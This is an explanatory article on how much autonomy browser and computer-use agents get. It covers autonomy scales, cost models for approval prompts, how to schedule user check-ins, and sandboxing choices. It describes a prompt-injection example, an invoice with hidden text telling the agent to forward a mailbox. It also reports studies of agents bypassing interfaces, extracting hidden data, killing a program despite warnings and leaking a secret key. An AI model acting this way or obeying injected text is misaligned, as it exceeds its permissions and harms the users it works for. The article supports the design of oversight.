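# Graduated autonomy for browser and computer-use agents: how much independent action to grant and how often to ask permission

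## What browser and computer-use agents do, and what it means to give them autonomy

A *computer-use agent* is an AI system that operates software through the screen, mouse and keyboard, or through equivalent browser commands. A *browser agent* is a computer-use agent that acts only inside a web browser. People give these agents tedious chores such as filling in forms, ordering groceries and copying customer records from one system to another. OpenAI released one called Operator to paying users in the United States in January 2025 and merged it into ChatGPT that July. Anthropic now lets its Claude models operate a user's own desktop. Google has built similar control of browsers, desktops and phones into Gemini 3.5 Flash, according to The Decoder's *Google bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash*.

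Such an agent saves time only when its user doesn't have to watch it, but an unwatched agent can send, buy, delete or disclose things in the user's name. Its designers therefore have to decide how much it may do alone.

### The working loop

The user states a goal in ordinary language. The agent then looks at the software, usually through a screenshot, but sometimes through the page's underlying structure (the browser's tree of buttons, links and fields) or both. Its model picks an action, such as clicking a point on the screen, typing or scrolling. The software responds, the agent looks again, and the cycle repeats until the agent judges the goal reached, gets stuck or runs out of steps. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) describes this cycle for a browser and adds that a stuck agent hands control back to the user.

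*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, describes the agent's loop as a policy π(aₜ | hₜ, oₜ, g, c). At step t the agent chooses an action aₜ given its running memory hₜ, its latest observation oₜ, the user's goal g and a set of constraints c, such as a spending limit. The observation is always partial. A screenshot does not show an email that has just arrived in another window, and the page may have changed since the agent captured it.

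An agent can click the mouse in almost any program, but a small error in position means clicking the wrong button. A direct command to a program replaces dozens of clicks and leaves a cleaner record, but a wrong command can do more damage than a wrong click. Most products use both methods. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* explains that Claude first tries a connector (a direct link to a service such as Gmail or Slack), then a browser, and only then the screen, which is slower and more error-prone.

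### One task, followed through

Suppose a user asks an agent to collect last month's invoices from three vendors' sites and email a summary to accounts. The agent opens the first site, finds the billing page and downloads a file. If it picks the wrong month, it can go back and download the right one without causing any harm. On the second site, a "Pay now" button sits beside "Download", and a misplaced click could pay a bill twice. The vendor would probably refund the money, but someone in accounts would have to write and ask for it. The agent then adds up the totals. A mistake here is harmless while the summary is still a draft, but does a good deal of harm once accounts has made a payment based on it. Finally, the agent sends the email. If it accepted the wrong address from an autocomplete list, the company's invoices go to a stranger, and nobody can recall the message after the few seconds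 that some mail programs allow.

These actions all appear on screen as the same small pointer movement. Chen and colleagues argue that a click means little in itself but can be high-risk if it confirms a destructive operation.

A *check-in* is any point at which the agent stops and involves the user, whether for approval, information or a choice. An *approval prompt* is a check-in where the agent asks the user to allow or deny a proposed action, such as sending an email. With *plan approval*, the user makes one decision that covers a described series of actions, such as visiting three particular sites, downloading certain files and writing to a given address. A *standing permission*, such as "always allow on this site", stays in force for later actions. In a *takeover*, the user operates the browser or machine directly, for instance to type a password, while the agent waits. An *unsupervised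 run* is the stretch of work between two check-ins or user interventions.

Products bundle some of these choices into a *permission mode*, a setting that determines whether the user, an *automated reviewer* or nobody reviews the agent's actions. An automated reviewer is a separate model or classifier that allows or blocks each proposed action in place of the user. This is useful because a single task can involve hundreds of actions. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, reports an average of 318 tool calls per task for Claude Opus 4.7. A user who had to answer 318 prompts would soon stop reading them, a decline in attention called *approval fatigue*.

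### Where the harm comes from

The agent may misread the request, for example by taking "last month" to mean the last thirty days or by losing track of a limit the user set. In one XLANG Lab task about purchase orders, a chat message arrives midway and overrides an earlier rule, but agents kept following the old rule. In another, weaker agents submitted an incomplete visa-related application when they could have asked the user for the missing financial evidence.

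An agent can also understand the request but make a mistake in carrying it out. XLANG Lab built a travel-booking page on which a promotional pop-up keeps moving. The agent finds the close button in its screenshot, decides to click it, and clicks where the button used to be. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) scored agents on each stage of a task and also found click errors, along with actions unrelated to the current stage.

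The remaining source of harm is another person, who can use *prompt injection*, which means placing text in a web page, email or file to make the agent follow instructions from someone other than its user. One of the invoices might contain an instruction, in white type on a white background, to forward the rest of the mailbox to an outside address. The attack is possible because the user's instructions and the vendor's document reach the model through the same channel. Chen and colleagues call such input "mixed-trust". An agent can read and click accurately while carrying out the attacker's instructions. Anthropic scans for signs of injection when Claude operates a computer, but acknowledges that its safeguards are imperfect.

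These causes need different remedies. Asking the user a question at the start can clear up a misreading but won't help with a moving pop-up. A confirmation prompt just before the email is sent could catch any of the three, if it shows the true recipient and attachments and the user reads it.

Some behaviour doesn't fit neatly into one category. XLANG Lab examined 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and found that the agents bypassed the visible interface in about 33% of tasks and extracted hidden application data in about 14%, typically after meeting an obstacle. One agent repeatedly killed an office program and ignored its warnings about document recovery. This case fits best with misreadings, since the agent took a request to finish a job as permission to finish it by any means, without any injected instructions or slip in execution. Newer models may be better behaved. OpenAI's *GPT-6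 Astra* reports that the model scored 2.4% on a set of computer-use tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour, where lower is better, compared with 22.0% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol and 11.5% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI built and ran that test itself.

### Capability and autonomy

An agent's *capability* is what it can do, and its *autonomy* is what it may do without a person. The two are easy to confuse because developers tend to give better models more freedom, though they don't have to. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement, and they argue that developers can set it deliberately. A model that tops every benchmark has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a much weaker model can reasonably run unattended on a narrow, simple job.

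They also separate autonomy from *agency*, the capacity to carry out intended actions, which depends on the tools available. An agent that has only a calculator and does sums all night without supervision has high autonomy and low agency. For the invoice task, the designer must therefore make at least two separate decisions, about how often the agent must stop and what it can access. That access differs greatly between a fresh virtual machine and the user's own logged-in browser.

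### Scales of autonomy

Engineers were grading automation long before language models existed. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) recounts that Sheridan and Verplank devised a ten-level scale for undersea teleoperation. At level 1 the human does everything. At level 5 the machine carries out its suggestion if the human approves, which is how an approval prompt works. At level 6 the human has a limited time to veto the action, at level 7 the machine acts and then reports, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human.

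Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens later applied such levels separately to four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. In the invoice task, for example, a user may be happy for the agent to find and total the invoices unsupervised but still want to approve the email.

Feng and colleagues grade the user's role instead. They illustrate their five levels with one research request, holding the model, tools and computer constant, so that only the autonomy varies. The same can be done with the invoices:

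| Level | The user's role | Division of work | The invoice task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and drives; the agent helps on request | The user opens each site and asks the agent to find the download link |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work; the user can take over at any time | The user edits the plan, fetches one invoice and leaves two to the agent |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and acts, and seeks feedback and preferences | The agent asks what the summary should contain |
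| 4 | Approver | The agent involves the user only for blockers, credentials and consequential actions | The agent asks for a password, and later for permission to send |
| 5 | Observer | The agent decides everything; the user can watch or switch it off | The user finds the email in the sent folder |

The difference between levels 3 and 4 is subtle. In Feng and colleagues' example, the level 3 agent may ask what the user wants from a report, while the level 4 agent has already chosen a bulleted document and asks the user to approve or reject it.

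A single autonomy level does not show how much harm an action could do if it went wrong, how long the agent works between check-ins, or which accounts it can reach. A level 4 agent might run for two minutes or all night. Real products can also fit more than one level. Feng and colleagues class Operator at level 2, yet an agent that shops alone and asks before it submits the order looks a lot like their level 4.

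An agent's level also doesn't indicate whether the user's involvement is meaningful. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open problems of level 4, and they observe that a level 4 agent that needs only one simple approval to do something dangerous poses much the same risk as a level 5 agent that does it alone. Their proposed method for measuring autonomy also depends on capability, which their definition was meant to exclude. An evaluator would first run the agent with no help, then add user involvement round by round until the agent reaches a set success rate, and assign the level based on the help it needed. A better model would therefore earn a higher level even if its permissions stayed the same.

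### How reliable the agents are now

OSWorld 2.0 tests agents on 108 tasks similar to the invoice example. The tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent must file an expense claim by reading the policy, finding receipts in an inbox, matching them against bank charges, and dealing with an email that arrives midway. It must also ask the user about an inconsistency before submitting the claim. Graders check the final state against an average of about 27 checkpoints per task.

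This produces two scores, one partial and one binary. Let sᵢ, between 0 and 1, be the credit an agent earns on task i of N. The partial score is the average credit as a percentage, or 100 × Σsᵢ / N in the notation of *RSIAgent* (2026). The binary score is the percentage of tasks with sᵢ = 1, so an agent that misses a single checkpoint gets nothing for that task.

In June 2026, XLANG Lab's best result for full completion was 20.6%, by Claude Opus 4.8; GPT-5.5 reached 13.0%. Steel.dev's tracker has since put the best result at 32.0%, by Muse Spark 1.3. AnotherWrapper's *OSWorld 2.0 (Strict)* (2026), an aggregator's table, lists a higher figure of 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1. That figure needs caution because OpenAI notes that Anthropic's system card for the model used modified tasks and grading.

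Scores are much higher with partial credit, which gave Opus 4.8 54.8% in June. On the August release, OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, 70.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These later figures cover only the 82 tasks that work without internet access, so they can't be compared directly with the June score. They also leave out the newest models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, as IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports.

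The two scores can differ so much because an agent must pass every checkpoint to fully complete a task. If an agent passed each of 27 equal checkpoints independently 95% of the time, it would average 95% partial credit but fully complete only 0.95²⁷, or about 25%, of its tasks. Under the same assumption, an agent with a 54.8% pass rate per checkpoint would fully complete about one task in ten million, but Opus 4.8 fully completed one in five. Its failures must therefore be concentrated in some tasks, while it gets others entirely right. Full completion is the better guide for a user who plans to leave the agent alone, and partial credit for one who will check and finish its work. Neither score measures damage done along the way. XLANG Lab's separate safety checks caught an agent that successfully published a code repository with a secret access key inside.

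Scores are much higher on the original OSWorld. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) shows a top score of 90.2%, but the median task there takes a person about two minutes. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed 20–24% of tasks under 45 minutes, and no model that XLANG Lab plotted completed any task longer than 163 minutes. Still, task length is a poor predictor of what an agent can handle. Of the tasks that take a person less than half an hour, only 11.1% were easy for the agents and 44.4% were hard, often because the screen changed faster than the agent could observe it.

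## Weighing the cost of asking against the cost of an error

Every check-in interrupts the person the agent is supposed to relieve, so designers need a way to tell when an interruption is worth it. They usually compare the expected burden of asking with the expected harm from an error. The basic version of this comparison comes from a 1990s calendar assistant.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

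*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, an experimental Microsoft add-on that read a user's email to help schedule calendar appointments. For each new message, a classifier trained on about 1,000 messages estimated the probability, here called g, that the user wanted to schedule something. LookOut could then fill in the appointment, ask the user about it, or do nothing.

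Each option turns out differently depending on whether the user wanted the appointment, so its expected utility is a weighted average of two outcomes. For acting, this is

EU(act) = g × u(act, wanted) + (1 − g) × u(act, unwanted)

and the formulas for asking and for doing nothing have the same shape. The system picks the option with the highest expected utility. The utilities below are invented to show how this works.

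| | User wants the appointment | User doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 0.8 |

With these numbers, doing nothing is best when g is below 22%, asking is best between 22% and 86%, and acting is best above 86%. If LookOut couldn't ask, it would act only when g was above 50%. Asking is best in the middle range because a needless question is a small nuisance compared with a needless appointment.

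The thresholds depend on the user's situation. Horvitz pointed out that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the probability the system needs before it acts. When the user is in a hurry, a missed chance to help does more harm, so the threshold falls. LookOut also let users set the two thresholds directly, without specifying utilities.

The method extends to any number of options. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) treats Horvitz's analysis as a case of a more general rule. Each option's expected utility is a straight line in g, and the best option at any value of g is the one whose line is highest there.

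### A rule for a single approval prompt

A browser agent must decide whether to take its next action or ask the user first. If the action has probability p of being wrong, and a wrong action would cause a loss L, then acting without asking has an expected loss of p × L.

Asking costs c, the value of the user's time and lost concentration, and it doesn't remove the whole risk, because the user may approve a bad action. If the user catches an error with probability q, the expected cost of asking is c + (1 − q) × p × L. Asking is therefore cheaper when

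q × p × L > c

This is Horvitz's comparison between asking and acting, with the utilities written as costs. It assumes that a caught error adds no further cost and that the user never rejects a correct action.

Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of paying the wrong invoice, the mistake would cost $100, and an approval prompt takes 50 cents' worth of the user's attention. A user who catches 80% of errors avoids 0.8 × 0.02 × $100 = $1.60 of expected loss, so the prompt is worth showing. A user who catches 20% avoids only 40 cents, so it would be better to let the agent pay without asking. The break-even catch rate is 25%, so a designer has to consider how often the user catches errors, as well as the action itself, when deciding whether the agent should ask.

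If the user catches every fault, q equals 1 and the rule reduces to the standard cost-loss rule, under which review is worthwhile when the probability of a fault exceeds c ÷ L. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) applies this rule to checking a model's answers. At a 30% chance of a fault, for example, review is worthwhile only if c is less than 30% of L. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives the version with an imperfect reviewer, for software that reads financial documents. It also notes that reviewers can introduce errors, which would make q × p × L overstate the benefit of asking.

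Many safeguards are based only on p, and stop the agent when its confidence is low. This leads to unnecessary questions about mistakes that do little harm. A web search and a bank transfer might each have a 20% chance of being wrong, but the user can simply repeat the search. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) simulated 20-action tasks to measure how much this matters. Every method could verify an action automatically, try it in a sandbox, or send it to the user for approval, and the main methods had the same computing budget. Without safeguards, 32.8% of tasks included a seriously harmful error. Ranking actions by their probability of failure cut that to 14.8% and sent 6.9% of actions to the user. Ranking them by probability times consequence cut it to 5.8%, but sent 12.6% of actions to the user. A third method, which also factored in the demand on the user's attention, cut it to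 7.0% and sent 8.7% of actions to the user.

The simulation supports the p × L part of the rule but provides little evidence about q, because Zhang and colleagues assumed that human approval removes 96% of errors. If real users catch far fewer, the methods that rely on approval lose much of their advantage.

Applying the rule one prompt at a time is also slightly wrong, because q and c depend on each other and on the other prompts in the task. A user who spends longer on a prompt catches more errors, up to a point. *Queue & AI* (2026) models this by letting the avoidable part of the risk shrink exponentially with review time, while each second of review delays other work waiting for the reviewer. Below a certain error probability, it is best not to review at all. Frequent prompts can also lower q through approval fatigue. Suppose sending an email to the wrong person would cost $1,000, and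 p is again 2%. A prompt is worth $16 to a user who catches 80% of errors. If a run of trivial prompts earlier in the task has lowered the catch rate to 50%, the same prompt is worth $10, so the trivial prompts have cost $6 in addition to the time spent answering them.

An attacker who uses prompt injection raises the error probability p for a particular action, and will choose an action where the loss L is large. The average error rate from ordinary use is therefore a poor estimate of p during an attack.

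### Questions that might change the plan

An approval prompt asks about one proposed action, but an agent can weigh costs the same way when deciding whether to ask which of several things the user meant. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the agent lists the user's possible intentions with a probability for each and calculates the expected utility of its best action. For each question it could ask, it considers the possible answers, updates the probabilities for each answer, and calculates how well it could then act. The average improvement is the question's value of information. The agent asks the question whose value most exceeds the cost of asking, and acts without asking if no question's value exceeds that cost.

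Suppose "last month's invoices" means the calendar month with probability 80% and the last thirty days with probability 20%, and the wrong choice wastes $10 of work. If the agent picks the calendar month without asking, the expected loss is $2. A question that resolves the ambiguity is therefore worth $2, and the agent should ask if the interruption costs less than that. If every invoice falls in both periods, the question is worth nothing because the answer can't change what the agent does, even if the agent is unsure which period the user meant.

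Dong and colleagues tested the method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and a shopping site, where they removed details such as size or colour from the request. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. In the guessing and diagnosis tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it lost at the two highest penalties for asking. At the highest penalty, the best policy was to ask nothing and score 0, but the agent kept asking and scored −0.96.

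The agent's own estimates are probably the weak point. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) found that a fixed budget of interruptions earned 3.0 to 4.2 more reward points than a value-of-information threshold at equal expected cost. Among the questions that passed the threshold, the estimated value had no rank correlation with the value a judge assigned afterwards. The threshold measured how much more certain the agent would become and ignored the stakes, so this result counts against a simplified form of the method. The full method would also depend on the accuracy of the agent's estimates.

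### How small errors add up

The 2% in the invoice example is the chance of error in one action, and the chance of at least one error grows with the number of actions. If an agent gets each step right with probability r, independently of the others, it completes n steps without error with probability rⁿ. An agent completes 30 steps without error about 55% of the time at 98% reliability and about 97% of the time at 99.9%. Claude Opus 4.7 averages 318 tool calls per OSWorld 2.0 task, and even at 99.9% reliability, an agent would complete that many without error only 73% of the time.

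This makes one check before sending worth much more than a check at any single step. Suppose the agent takes 30 steps to prepare an email, each step is 98% reliable, and any mistake carries through to the email. The chance that the email is wrong is then 45%, and if a faulty email costs $100, the expected loss is $45. But the user has to spot an error that may have occurred 29 steps earlier, so q probably falls as p rises.

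The formula assumes that failures are independent, which is only roughly true, and its predictions can be too low or too high. When failures cluster, as they do on OSWorld 2.0, clean runs are more common than the formula predicts. *h1* (2025) reports the opposite for a language model on chained arithmetic problems. Its success rate on single problems predicted that it would solve 69% of two-problem chains and 58% of three-problem chains, but it solved only 39% and 18%.

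An early mistake can cause later ones. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) examined failed agent runs by hand and estimated that about a third of the failures on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, resembled errors provoked by the agent's earlier errors. The paper acknowledges that judging individual steps in such tasks is subjective.

Compounding also explains why the best policy often lies between reviewing everything and reviewing nothing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a small conceptual model of this. Let a be the share of actions that nobody reviews, c the cost of reviewing one action, h the basic harm expected from one unreviewed action, and β the extent to which unreviewed errors feed on each other. The cost per action is

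c(1 − a) + h × a × (1 + βa)

If β is zero, the cost is linear in a, so the designer should review every action when the harm per action, h, exceeds the review cost, c, and none when it doesn't. If β is positive, the last few unreviewed actions are the most dangerous because they build on many other unreviewed ones. In the published example, 78% of actions go unreviewed when the harm per action is a third of the review cost, but only 8% do when it is 80% of the review cost. These figures depend entirely on the chosen parameters, and the model doesn't specify which actions to review.

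### Deciding where the checks go

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) study that question for a task with a known sequence of steps. They first watched eight people supervise three real agents (Manus, ChatGPT Agent and Browser Use) on five tasks, including booking travel, filling a grocery cart and turning scanned invoices into a spreadsheet. For most tasks, participants saw the result only at the end.

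Users tended to follow the same four steps. They *confirmed* the result by comparing the final screen with what they had asked for. If it looked wrong, they *diagnosed* the problem by going through the history from the beginning until they found the first bad step. They then *corrected* the agent by telling it what to change, and waited while it *redid* the work from that point.

Seven of the eight participants disliked checking only at the end. Being able to take over during the run didn't help much, since six of them said they still didn't know when to look. The agent's own account didn't always help either. In one travel task, the activity list recorded a click on 4 July while the screenshot showed 9 July.

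Zhou and colleagues modeled this cycle as a scheduling problem. Suppose the user has verified every step up to i and will next check after step j. If steps i + 1 to j are all right, the user only needs time to confirm them, and the task continues from j. If step m is the first wrong one, every later step counts as wrong too. The user inspects steps i + 1 to m, and the agent redoes m to j.

Write C for the time to confirm, D for the time to inspect one step during diagnosis and R for the time to redo one step. Let V(i) be the lowest expected time needed to finish from a verified step i. With constant times, the expected cost of placing the next check at j is

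T(i, j) = C + P(i, j) × V(j) + Σ F(i, m) × [D(m − i) + R(j − m + 1) + V(m − 1)]

Here P(i, j) is the chance that all the steps from i + 1 to j are right, F(i, m) is the chance that step m is the first wrong one, and the sum runs over m from i + 1 to j. The formula includes V(m − 1) because the redone steps still need checking and can fail again at the same rate. It omits the time the user spends writing corrections because every error eventually needs one and the schedule doesn't affect the number of errors.

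V(i) is the smallest T(i, j) over all possible next checks. A dynamic program computes these values backwards from the last step, where V is zero, storing each answer for use in the steps before it. The resulting table gives the best next check from any verified step. If a correction changes the agent's plan, the program runs again on the steps that remain.

#### A two-step task

Suppose a task has two steps, each 90% reliable, and that confirming a step, inspecting an error and waiting for a redo each take one unit of time. Once step one is verified, the user must confirm step two at least once. With probability 0.1, step two is wrong, and the user must inspect it, wait for the redo and confirm again, with the same chance of error. The expected remaining time is therefore V(1) = 1 + 0.1 × (2 + V(1)), which gives about 1.33.

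With a single check at the end, there are two ways to go wrong. An error in step one costs one inspection and two redone steps, and sends the task back to the start. An error in step two costs two inspections and one redone step. The expected time is

1 + 0.1 × (3 + V(0)) + 0.09 × (3 + 1.33) = 1.69 + 0.1 × V(0)

With the first check after step one, it is

1 + 0.9 × 1.33 + 0.1 × (2 + V(0)) = 2.40 + 0.1 × V(0)

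A single check at the end has the lower cost, so V(0) is 1.69 ÷ 0.9, or 1.88. The early check has a cost of 2.59. At 90% reliability, the user should wait until the end to check.

At 50% reliability, the same calculation gives 8.25 for the single check and 8 for the early one, so the order reverses. The switch comes at about 62% reliability. This threshold is low because the task is so short that an early error spoils only one later step. In a longer task, an early error could spoil more work.

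Zhou and colleagues ran the model on a 16-step image-editing task, setting the time needed to confirm at 10 seconds, to inspect a step at 3 seconds and to redo one at 10 seconds. When steps were 70% reliable or less, the model placed a check after nearly every step. Above 80%, the number of checks fell quickly, and at 99% only the final check remained. When four steps in the middle were less reliable than the rest, the checks clustered around them.

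A "step" here is something like adding an item to a cart, which may take many clicks. Anyone who applies the model has to measure reliability per step, not per click, because an agent that is 99% reliable per click can still get one item in ten wrong.

### Testing the schedule on users

To test whether the schedule saves time in practice, Zhou and colleagues had 48 people from a university community supervise a simulated agent on three tasks: an 8-step shopping task, a 12-step image-editing task and a 16-step task in the cooking game Overcooked. The schedules were based on assumed per-step reliabilities of 87.5%, 91% and 93%, at which the agent would finish each task without an error about a third of the time. Participants did each task twice, once with the model's intermediate checks and once with a single check at the end. The order varied, and the planted error was in the same place both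 times.

Intermediate checks cut the average time by 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds. Participants spent more time confirming, but less time looking for errors and waiting for the agent to redo work. Each confirmation was 38% quicker on average, because the user had fewer steps to think about. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the intermediate checks and seven preferred a single check at the end.

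The saving depended heavily on when the error occurred. Intermediate checks saved about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle. When it came late, they added 4.5%, because the user had stopped several times to approve correct work.

All the paired trials contained an error, so the 13.54% saving is a fair estimate only for runs in which something goes wrong. The study's own settings imply that about one run in three would have no errors, and in those runs extra checks can only add time. Each participant also completed one error-free trial, but with only one of the two schedules, so these trials can't show how the schedules compare when nothing goes wrong. The average saving over all runs would be smaller than 13.54%, and it would shrink further as agents improved.

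The user study doesn't show that the exact placement of the checks matters much either, because it compared the model's schedule only with a single check at the end. Zhou and colleagues also ran a simulation that placed checks at random, at many frequencies. Too few checks led to long redos, and too many checks wasted time on confirmation. The model's schedule did only slightly better than the best random one. A designer who chooses roughly the right number of checks can probably get most of the benefit without solving the recursion.

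A different kind of experiment gives some support to the finding about early errors. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed a piece of information from an agent's instructions and supplied it later, at a fixed point in the run. The agents worked mainly through software tools, and they took only 6 to 20 actions on the benchmark with the clearest results. The experiment measured whether an agent succeeded at least once in three attempts.

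Agents that were never told a missing goal succeeded 40% of the time. Supplying the goal after a tenth of the run raised this to 78%, close to the 80% they reached with full instructions. Supplying it after three-tenths raised success only to 50%, and after seven-tenths it no longer helped. Timing mattered less for missing inputs, such as which data source to use. Success was 33% without the input, 46% when agents received it early, and 36% when they received it halfway through. Gulati and colleagues conclude that inputs keep their value until about halfway, but the gain at that point is only three percentage points. For the invoice task, this suggests settling what "last month" means before the agent opens the first site.

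### When an error can't be undone

Zhou and colleagues' model counts only time. It also assumes that each step is clearly right or wrong, that the user always recognises a wrong step, and that the agent can redo anything. Their first study casts doubt on the assumption about users, since participants missed an existing error in five of 40 trials. Two of those five were hotel bookings, where it was unclear whether choosing a more expensive hotel in a better location counted as a mistake. The main study used a simulated agent and put nobody's money or data at risk.

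The last assumption matters most for an agent that can send messages and buy things. Suppose the agent in the invoice task adds up the totals and then emails them to the accounts department. A check after the email might find that a total is wrong, but by then the accounts department has it and may already have paid.

The two-step example can include this as a loss L, measured in the same units of time, that occurs whenever an error in step one survives until step two is complete. Only the early check prevents this loss. At 90% reliability, the loss adds 0.1 × L on average to the time for the single check at the end, while the early check takes 0.71 units longer if the loss is ignored. The early check is therefore better once L exceeds 7.1 units.

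| Reliability per step | Irreversible loss | Single check at the end | First check after step one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | None | 1.88 | 2.59 |
| 50% | None | 8.25 | 8.00 |
| 90% | 10 units | 2.96 | 2.67 |

If one unit is ten seconds, a loss of 7.1 units is only 71 seconds of the user's time, or about 59 cents at $30 an hour. Even at 99% reliability, where an early check saves almost no rework, the check is worthwhile once the loss exceeds 97 units, or about $8. Sending the accounts department a wrong total could easily cost more than that. A schedule that minimises time alone would leave checking until the end in both cases.

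These thresholds still depend on the user catching every error. If the user catches only some, the loss has to be larger before the early check is worthwhile, as in the q × p × L rule.

Zhou and colleagues suggest two extensions: counting money and risk as costs, as well as time, and requiring checks before high-stakes actions whatever the agent's estimated accuracy. The case for mandatory checks is stronger than the formula implies, because the accuracy estimate may be wrong. If an agent is believed to be wrong one time in a thousand but is really wrong one time in fifty, the designer undervalues every check by a factor of twenty. Estimating such small error rates from a track record takes a great many runs.

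The model also places its checks after a step is complete, which is too late if the agent picks the wrong recipient when sending.

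## Where the agent runs and what it can reach

The loss L from a wrong action depends heavily on where the agent is working. With the earlier figures of a 50-cent prompt, a 2% error rate and a user who catches 80% of errors, a prompt is worth showing only if an error would cost more than $0.50 ÷ (0.8 × 0.02), or about $31. If the agent deletes a folder of invoices from a disposable machine that holds only duplicates, the user loses a few minutes. If it deletes the only copies from the user's own computer, the loss could easily exceed $31. A designer can therefore make some prompts unnecessary by changing where the agent runs, even if the agent's error rate stays the same.

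Running an agent on a disposable machine only helps with harm that stays on that machine. An email to the wrong address does the same damage whether the agent sends it from there or from the user's laptop.

### Four settings

An agent can work in a remote virtual machine, in a browser profile, in the browser the user already uses, or across the whole desktop. A *remote virtual machine* is a simulated computer on a provider's servers. A *browser profile* is a separate set of cookies, saved passwords and history within a browser on the user's own computer.

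| Setting | Accounts it exposes | Files it exposes | Credentials it exposes | What a wrong click can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote virtual machine | Those the user logs in to there | Those the user uploads or the agent downloads | None at first, then the sessions the user opens | Spoil a copy, or do real harm in an account the user has opened |
| Separate browser profile | Those the user logs in to in that profile | Downloads, and files the agent can upload through the browser | That profile's sessions and saved passwords | The same, but from the user's own computer and network |
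| The user's logged-in browser | Every site with a live session, such as mail, shops and banks | The same, plus anything in online storage | All live sessions and saved passwords | Buy, send or delete in any of those accounts |
| The whole desktop | All of these, plus accounts open in desktop programs | Any file that an allowed program can open | Anything on screen, including login codes | Change local files, or act in any allowed program |

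The remote machine is the safest place to start, but each login makes it less isolated. Cloudflare's *Browser Run* (2026) describes a service that gives agents a browser on Cloudflare's network and lets a person take over at a login page, then hand back control. The agent is then working in a real account. For the invoice task, the user would have to log in to three vendor accounts and the company's mail, so the agent could still pay a bill twice or write to a stranger, but it couldn't reach the user's bank account or family photos.

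A fresh browser profile offers much of the same protection as a remote machine, because websites recognise a returning user by a session cookie and the new profile has none. However, the browser is still on the user's network and may be able to open internal company pages that a remote machine couldn't reach.

An agent running in the user's everyday browser can work without logging in, because, as the password-manager company Bitwarden points out, it can use existing sessions with whatever access the user already has. If the user logged in to their bank last week for an unrelated reason and that session is still open, the agent can use it too.

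Of the places an agent can run, the user's desktop exposes the most. Anthropic states that no sandbox separates Claude from the user's applications when it operates a computer. A *sandbox* is a restricted environment that limits what a program can read, change or contact. Claude's screenshots can also capture any private information visible on the screen.

Designers still choose the more exposed settings because a remote machine doesn't have the user's files or logged-in accounts, and a user who must supply them all may find it quicker to do the job by hand.

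### Limits that software enforces and limits the model learns

*Enforced limits* are built into software outside the model, which blocks a forbidden action whatever the model has decided. *Learned limits* depend on the model's training or instructions and hold only while the model follows them.

Anthropic's desktop agent has both limits enforced by software and limits learned in training. The software automatically denies any request to use an app on the user's blocklist. Anthropic also trains Claude to avoid trading stocks and entering sensitive data, but tells users not to rely on that training instead of blocking sensitive apps. Trading platforms are blocked by default. However, an app block doesn't in itself cover a broker's website in an allowed browser, so Claude's training may be the only limit there.

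Prompt injection is the main reason to prefer enforced limits. Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Can Be Used To Hijack AI Agents, Chrome Warns* reports Google's guidance for developers who use WebMCP, which lets websites offer functions directly to agents. Some models have safeguards against injection, but Google warns that because models behave probabilistically, it is "impossible to guarantee safety inside the model itself". This also applies to agents that read ordinary web pages.

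In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) compare two ways to limit which files a coding agent can read. If a rule restricts the agent to the project folder, software can check every file access against it. If another model must instead judge whether reading a system file is relevant to fixing a web app, the answer depends on assumptions the user never stated. They are equally doubtful about written policies, such as the instruction files that coding agents read at the start of a session, because an attacker may have compromised the model that interprets them.

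Wang and colleagues found that 16 of the 21 agent systems they examined let users configure boundaries such as permitted folders or network ranges. This shows that companies find such boundaries practical, but not how much harm they prevent. The boundaries are also coarse. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that software can't determine whether deleting a project's temporary files is safe without understanding how the user works. A learned limit can account for what an action means, so it is still useful inside an enforced boundary.

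### Limits on sites

The simplest boundary for a browser agent is a list of sites. An *allowlist* permits only the sites on it, while a *blocklist* permits every site except those on it. If a designer leaves a needed site off an allowlist, the task is interrupted, whereas an unsafe site left off a blocklist stays open to the agent. An allowlist suits the invoice task, which needs only three vendors and a mail service, but it would make open-ended research tedious.

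Neither list controls what the agent does on a permitted site. The second vendor's "Pay now" button is on the same site as the invoice, so a rule that lets the agent download the invoice also lets it pay.

In December 2025, Google described a finer limit for Chrome's own agent, based on *origins*, the units browsers use to keep sites apart. An origin is a combination of protocol, host name and port, so a vendor's main site and its billing subdomain are different origins. For each task, Chrome keeps one set of origins that the agent may only read and another on which it may also click and type. The browser can withhold content from any other origin, even if that content is embedded in a page the agent is reading.

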